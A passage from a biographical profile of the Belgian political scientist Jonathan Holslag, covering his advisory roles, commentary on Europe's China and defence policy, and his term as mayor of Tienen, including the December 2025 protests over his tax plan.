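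Some of Holslag's advisory work is not public. He says he has briefed NATO, the heads of Europe's navies and the committee of ambassadors that prepares EU security policy, and has taken part in forecasting groups for the intelligence services of two countries, which he does not name. But he has published some of his advice. VUB lists a 2021 chapter, "Balancing China's Rise: Why Small European Countries Matter", in a volume from Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence.

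In 2014 Holslag became a Rockefeller Fellow of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for politicians, business leaders and academics from Europe, North America and Asia. He later became the commission's director for the Benelux countries, according to HCSS. Also in 2014, he was a fellow at the Nobel Institute in Oslo and a European delegate to the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, an unofficial forum for security experts.

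Holslag helped start the Friday Group, a think tank of young Belgians supported by the King Baudouin Foundation, a large Belgian charity. Early on, he co-wrote a strategy paper for the foundation called "A divided country in a divided world". According to *Prof Dr Jonathan Holslag*, an early biography, the paper got wide press coverage and made the group known almost at once. The biography presents him as one of several people behind the group, while the 2017 CV lists him as its founder. The earlier version is probably more accurate, as he had less reason to simplify the story when the group was new.

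### Companies and universities

According to his CV, Holslag also advised companies in the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest firms by revenue, on their Asia strategies, and often spoke at private meetings of directors and senior managers. The CV lists invitations in the preceding months from Rabobank, Shell, Siemens, Thales, Merit Capital, Credendo, Honeywell, Unilever, KPMG and the Dutch employers' association. He does not give any fees or separate paid advice from talks.

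Holslag lists guest lectures in China at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities and the Central Party School, and elsewhere at Harvard, Columbia, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Delhi University and the National University of Singapore. EGN, a business network, also mentions the Party School and adds Sciences Po in Paris, though its biography may rest on information he supplied.

According to the CV, he joined an advisory committee on globalisation for China's president, Hu Jintao, in 2010. The entry includes no details about what the committee did or how often it met. If the entry is correct, he had some access in Beijing while he was publishing warnings about China's military rise.

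### Columns and press reputation

By July 2009 Holslag was commenting on international affairs for the Flemish newspaper De Morgen, according to The Globalist, which published his article "Civil Unrest and China's Growing Pains" that month. In it he compared China's troubles with those of countries that had industrialised quickly before it.

He was writing more often by 2017. His CV lists a weekly column in the Flemish news magazine Knack and a monthly column on Asia in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. He had also published shorter pieces in the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, and given television interviews to CNN, the BBC, Al Jazeera and China's state broadcaster.

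According to his CV, Singapore's Straits Times named him one of Europe's most influential Asia experts in 2015. HCSS repeats the sentence almost word for word, so it probably came from him and isn't separate evidence. Even if the newspaper did write this, the description doesn't show whom he influenced. The invitations from parliaments, armies and companies are better evidence that people wanted to hear him, but they don't show whether anyone acted on what he said.

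### Criticism of Europe's China policy

In the January 2020 interview with Kuo, Holslag said that the EU had begun calling China a "systemic rival" the year before but had not changed its policy to match. It had agreed rules for screening foreign investment but left the decisions to member states, most of which lacked the intelligence and staff to do the work. Its plan to compete with the Belt and Road Initiative looked good on paper but had little funding. He also thought the EU was wasting time trying to rescue the World Trade Organization while China gained from the delay.

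He took the same view of the 5G mobile networks that European countries were then starting to build. The EU was critical of relying on Chinese suppliers, he said, but member states remained "opportunistic". He added that Chinese diplomats were pressing Europeans to accept equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and that governments were cautious because they feared for European investments in China.

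Holslag thought "national ignorance" often explained the lack of a common China policy better than national interests, a common explanation that he found too generous. He complained that companies such as Volkswagen, BASF and BMW shaped Germany's China policy more than any long-term idea of the national interest. Officials admitted their frustration in private but continued to send trade delegations.

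Much of this proved correct. Later in January 2020 the EU recommended limits on high-risk 5G suppliers, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude them. In December 2020, with strong backing from Germany, the EU agreed in principle to an investment treaty with China. But he underestimated how quickly the mood could change. The European Parliament froze the treaty in May 2021, after Beijing imposed sanctions on several of its members, and most member states have since passed investment screening laws.

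Holslag acknowledged that many people in Brussels disagreed with him and considered Donald Trump a bigger challenge than China. He also criticized Trump, saying that if the West kept destroying itself, China would "only need to pick up the pieces". But he thought European officials used their dislike of Trump as an excuse for having no better policy of their own. Those officials have a stronger case now. In his second term Trump put tariffs on most European goods, and in January 2026 he threatened more to get control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. A European government could reasonably conclude that it should keep its options open with Beijing, which is the kind of hedging Holslag warned against.

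He answered that Europe should practise power politics itself. He gave Kuo two reasons why Americans should care. People who believed in shared democratic values should fear a historic defeat by dictatorship, and realists should fear a single power overshadowing all others in Europe and Asia, especially if the West kept pushing Russia towards China. Holslag connects the two reasons because he sees power as the means of protecting democratic values.

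### Defence and the territorial reserve

Kuo also asked about a possible NATO-China Council, modelled on the body NATO set up with Russia. Holslag said he had advised NATO to "engage China through strength". He argued that if NATO talked first and rearmed later, China could use the meetings to gather intelligence and gain experience while the military balance moved in its favour. He was willing to cooperate with China, but only after Europe had prepared.

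He proposed a division of labour in which European countries would take more responsibility for security between the North Atlantic and the Middle East, leaving the United States freer to act in Asia. European navies would rebuild their dominance along the main sea routes into the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Russia has missiles and other weapons for keeping enemy forces out of an area, and he called these a "good warm-up" for dealing with China's military modernisation.

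This was close to what he had told the Americans in 2012, when he wanted Europe to be useful in its own region before looking to the Pacific. His view of China had changed more, and he had clearly become less patient. In 2012 he had advised against balancing Chinese influence in Africa, while in 2020 he complained that nobody was seriously resisting China's "offensive mercantilism". The two positions concern different regions, so they do not directly contradict each other.

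European governments have moved towards his division of labour, mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine and Washington demanded it. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national output on defence and related areas by 2035. His plan has a weakness that he did not discuss with Kuo. If American forces concentrate on Asia, Europe will have to replace the capabilities they provide, including satellites, air transport and long-range missiles, which will take years.

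Holslag wrote about Belgium's own defences in the 2023 De Tijd article on a territorial reserve. VUB lists his co-authors as Verstraete, Alexander Mattelaer, Sven Biscop and Tanguy Struye de Swielande. Mattelaer was a VUB colleague, Biscop worked at the Egmont Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Brussels, and Struye taught at the French-speaking university in Louvain-la-Neuve.

A territorial reserve consists of part-time soldiers who serve mainly in their own country. They can guard ports, power stations and railways or help after a flood, which leaves the regular army free to fight abroad. The idea suits Belgium because NATO would depend on the port of Antwerp and the country's railways to move troops and equipment east in a war. The main difficulty is that reservists need instructors, weapons and barracks, and the Belgian army was short of all three after decades of cuts.

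The government has since taken up the general idea. In November 2025 the defence ministry invited 17-year-olds to apply for a year of paid voluntary service, partly to find future reservists. Holslag, a reserve officer, was one of several experts who had asked for a larger reserve, but the war in Ukraine probably influenced ministers more than any of them did.

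## Mayor of Tienen since December 2024

Holslag advised politicians for years before entering politics himself. In the Flemish municipal elections of 13 October 2024, his local party, Durf ("Dare"), came first in Tienen, a city east of Brussels that had 36,581 inhabitants at the start of that year, according to City Population's *Tienen*. Stad Tienen's city magazine, *tiens* (2024), reported that Durf would govern with two other lists, Tienen Anders ("Tienen Differently") and N-VA Plus, which is linked to the Flemish nationalist party N-VA.

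Holslag had probably been preparing for the role for about a year. Shortly before taking office, he told the VUB that he had learned more about domestic politics in the past twelve months than in twelve years as a professor. He also said that anyone who wants to improve the world has to "start locally, very concretely".

Durf's win was hard to predict from that June's election for the Flemish Parliament, in which the far-right party Vlaams Belang had come first in Tienen. That summer, the political scientist Sofie Hennau told UHasselt's magazine that national results are a poor guide to local ones, though the two are never entirely separate.

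### How he was chosen and what the office involves

Until 2024, the parties in a Flemish coalition could largely choose the mayor themselves. Keunen and De Cock list the new way of choosing mayors among several changes that year. According to the Vlaamse overheid, the Flemish public administration, the candidate with the most personal votes on the largest list now gets the first chance to form a majority. Once there is a coalition, the Flemish government appoints as mayor the Belgian citizen with the most personal votes in the coalition's largest group. Holslag therefore most likely had more personal votes than anyone else elected for Durf.

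Coming first in the election does not guarantee becoming mayor. In nearby Tielt-Winge, the winning party failed to find coalition partners in the two weeks it had, so the initiative passed to the runner-up, which formed a coalition without it, according to The Brussels Times' *Election objection in Tielt-Winge rejected*.

A Flemish mayor is responsible for public order and has a leading role in the local police. PZ Getevallei's *Besluitenlijst van de politieraad* (2024) lists Holslag's predecessor, Katrien Partyka, as chair of the council that oversees the police in Tienen and neighbouring municipalities. She still chaired it on 28 November, a week before the new city council first met.

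On most other matters, the mayor takes decisions jointly with the aldermen, who each look after particular policy areas. Much of the work of this college is routine, such as the certificate for dividing up land in the Heidestraat that it dealt with in August 2025 (Stad Tienen, *Afleveren verkavelingsattest Heidestraat*, 2025). The elected council votes on taxes and the budget, so a mayor needs his coalition's support for anything expensive.

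Holslag promised a "new political culture", but two of his seven aldermen, Gijsbrecht Huts and Wim Bergé, had already served under Partyka. Partyka's college appears in Stad Tienen's *Besluiten schepencollege 24 oktober 2023* (2023).

### His position at the VUB

Holslag left his work at the VUB on 1 December 2024, four days before the new council was due to take office. He had agreed with the university to work for Tienen for six years, a full council term. Koert Debeuf, a former adviser to the Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, took over his teaching, though Holslag planned to give a few guest lectures.

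Holslag is a professor on long-term leave from the VUB, though some biographies still say he teaches there. He did not rule out going back, saying that otherwise he "would have just resigned". But he made no promise to return, saying that nobody knows where they will be in six years.

The interviewer also asked whether the mayor's office was a stepping stone to higher office. Holslag laughed and said he heard the question several times a day. He said he had committed to six years, and that "we have to keep our promises to the voters" to give democracy a boost. He raised taxes a year later, which made the remark awkward.

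### World politics in a small city

Holslag told the VUB that as mayor he would go on following world politics and writing his columns, because international events have "a huge impact on the village street". His main example was a large citric acid producer in Tienen, which he did not name but which must be Citribel. He said the company wanted to invest in innovation and cleaner production, but Chinese competitors had thwarted those plans by undercutting it for years. He said such a case made his academic work "feel very concrete".

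The example fits the argument of *The Silk Road Trap* that subsidised Chinese exports drive out European producers who try to compete on quality and sustainability. It also shows how hard the problem is to solve. The EU has charged anti-dumping duties on Chinese citric acid since 2008 to offset prices it considers unfairly low. Such duties are one of its main trade defences, yet by Holslag's account the company was still in trouble. Either the duties were too low or cheap Chinese supply was only part of the problem.

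He admitted that a mayor could do nothing directly about dumping, but said he could use his contacts to "continue applying pressure at the European level". He also said that Flanders, Belgium and Europe were all watching from the sidelines and did not always use the powers they had.

His other example was the climate. Tienen lies in very fertile farmland, where drought and heavy rain damage crops and soil. The city was already spending money on this before he took office. According to *tiens*, it had just built the dykes of a retention basin at the Oorbeeksesteenweg to hold back water and mud, and the province was planning another in the village of Oplinter. A mayor can help decide where the water goes, so he has more influence over this problem than over Chinese exports.

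Local politics had also made Holslag think differently about his academic field. He compared geopolitics to a billiard table on which states bounce off each other, a familiar image among realists. He called local politics "a fluid mass" that depended heavily on personal relationships, which he suspected academic models could not capture. He said his year in politics had mainly taught him the importance of proximity and patience.

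### Integration and university funding

Holslag took the Vlaams Belang vote in June 2024 as a warning. He also cited a survey in which 41 per cent of residents said that too many foreigners lived in the city, and called this "a pretty telling signal". He proposed working harder on integration and community-building, so that people of different backgrounds could see a shared future. He did not mention specific measures, and the survey figure alone does not show what residents were unhappy about. Those worried about housing may want different measures from those worried about language or crime.

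He called the Flemish funding model for universities "completely unsustainable" because it makes them compete for students. Much of their teaching money depends on the number of credits that students take and pass, and total funding does not grow automatically with every new student. A university that does not grow while others do can therefore lose part of its share.

Holslag thought this led to a race to the bottom. As student numbers rise, teachers fall back on lectures and multiple-choice exams that test whether students can reproduce what they heard. Teachers no longer have time to guide students personally, set essays, simulate negotiations or take a group to an embassy. He thought this hurt disadvantaged students most, because they need teachers who know them. He had come to the VUB from technical education himself and had benefited from its small classes.

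He has a point about the incentive, but smaller groups cost more per student. Either the government would have to pay more or universities would have to admit fewer people, and admitting fewer could shut out students like the young Holslag. He said only that everyone would have to fight harder for the necessary resources. He said his worries about Flemish education were the hardest part of leaving, though he conceded he was "perhaps too worried".

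### The tax plan of December 2025

The biggest dispute of his first years in office was over money. Each new Flemish council draws up a plan for several years of spending and income. In the previous planning period, this plan had to end with a positive self-financing margin, according to *De Vlaamse gemeenten geven meer uit voor hun personeel*, a memo from Agentschap Binnenlands Bestuur, the Flemish agency for local government. The margin is the regular income a municipality has left after running costs and loan repayments.

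Tienen had little financial room. In a plan from Partyka's time, Stad Tienen (2022) projected a margin of €548,075 for 2026, about €15 per inhabitant. The city set its tax rules once per council term, and the rules under discussion in 2019 would expire in December 2025, according to notes of a council committee meeting (Stad Tienen, 2019). The new coalition had to decide by then what to charge from January 2026.

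Holslag had said that taxes would not go up, but he reversed this position in early December 2025, about two weeks before the council was due to discuss the tax plan. According to The Brussels Times' *Mass protest against tax hikes in Flemish Brabant town*, the plan included a higher personal income tax, a new city tax of €190 a year per household and a levy on businesses based on the size of their property. Some older business taxes would disappear.

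*New surface tax for businesses in Tienen*, a blog post by the company Aximas that is hostile to the plan, puts the new income tax rate at 8.6 per cent. According to *Living in Tienen*, on the anonymous website Waarwonen, the earlier rate was apparently 7.6 per cent, already above the Flemish average of 7.2. These rates are a percentage of the income tax a resident owes the state, not of income. One extra point therefore costs someone with a tax bill of €10,000 another €100 a year.

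According to Aximas, businesses would pay €0.70 per square metre of built and unbuilt land, with a minimum of €200 per site. The levy would raise about €2.1 million a year and replace a promotion tax and a tax on the power of companies' machinery. Aximas puts the household tax at €290, but The Brussels Times's figure of €190 is more likely to be right because it comes from a news report on the council meeting. With roughly 16,000 households in the city, a €190 tax would raise about €3 million a year before any exemptions.

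Hundreds of people protested on the Grote Markt, the main square, on the evening of the council meeting. This was most likely Thursday 18 December 2025. The Brussels Times mentions only a Thursday, the farmers' union Boerenbond places the protest at the end of December, and the following Thursday was Christmas Day. On their placards, protesters told "Professor Holslag" to stick to what he knew and accused him of milking the farmers dry. The town hall filled up and had to close its doors.

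### The objections and his defence

Farmers objected to the levy on land. Els Corbeels of Boerenbond said that farms often covered more than 20,000 square metres (two hectares) and that some farmers would pay an extra €14,000 a year, a fifth of their income. Her €14,000 figure matches the rate Aximas gives. But most Flemish farms are much larger than two hectares, so she was probably counting mainly farmyards and buildings.

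Corbeels's criticism was sound, because a tax on area ignores what a business earns from its land, and a farm earns far less per square metre than a shop or an office. Factories with large sites would also have faced higher bills, partly offset by the end of the machinery tax. The levy could therefore have raised costs for the kind of manufacturer Holslag wanted to protect from Chinese competition.

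Social organisations were more concerned about households. Luc Kinnaert of the Christian trade union ACV called the new charges "poverty taxes". The label fits the city tax if there are no exemptions, because €190 is a much larger share of a low income than of a high one. It fits the income tax less well, because people who owe the state little or no income tax also pay little or none to the city.

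Dirk Masquillier, director of SAAMO, an organisation that works against social exclusion, said that families already struggling with their bills would pay another €500 a year. The two taxes alone do not explain that figure. If the income tax rate rose by one point, a family would need a state tax bill of about €31,000 to pay €500 more, and no struggling family has a bill that high. He may have included other costs, such as the higher waste charges that Aximas also mentions. Masquillier was particularly surprised that Nele Daenen, an alderman from the socialist party Vooruit, supported the plan.

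Holslag told the meeting that nobody was approving the plan eagerly, "but it's necessary". The city had limited resources and faced high demands. It could have outsourced some services, he said, but had chosen to keep them and concentrate on cleanliness, safety and quality of life. That is a coherent political choice, and the city's thin margin supports his claim that something had to change. Neither explains why he had originally ruled out higher taxes, when the earlier projections already left so little room.

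He admitted that his party had fallen short of its pledge to work more closely with residents, saying, "We did not meet expectations there," and promised to put more effort into public participation. A year earlier, he had told the VUB that politicians must genuinely listen to people and take their concerns seriously, but residents had only two weeks between his change of position and the council meeting.

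### What happened afterwards

The coalition took the business levy off the agenda that evening and postponed it. The rest of the plan went to the council. The Brussels Times report does not give the result of the vote, but the council probably approved the plan then or soon afterwards, because the old tax rules were about to expire and the coalition had a majority.

The levy took almost six months longer. Boerenbond reported that the council approved a business tax on 1 June 2026, after the city revised the rules. Boerenbond welcomed the clarity but said the city had not addressed all of the farmers' concerns. The €0.70 rate comes from the December proposal and may no longer apply.

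Holslag stayed in office throughout the dispute. Stad Tienen's *Adviseren splitsing, Gilainstraat, Kabbeekvest* (2026), from the college meeting of 12 May 2026, lists him as mayor with the same seven aldermen as the previous summer. Daenen was still among them, so the coalition had survived the criticism from her own side.
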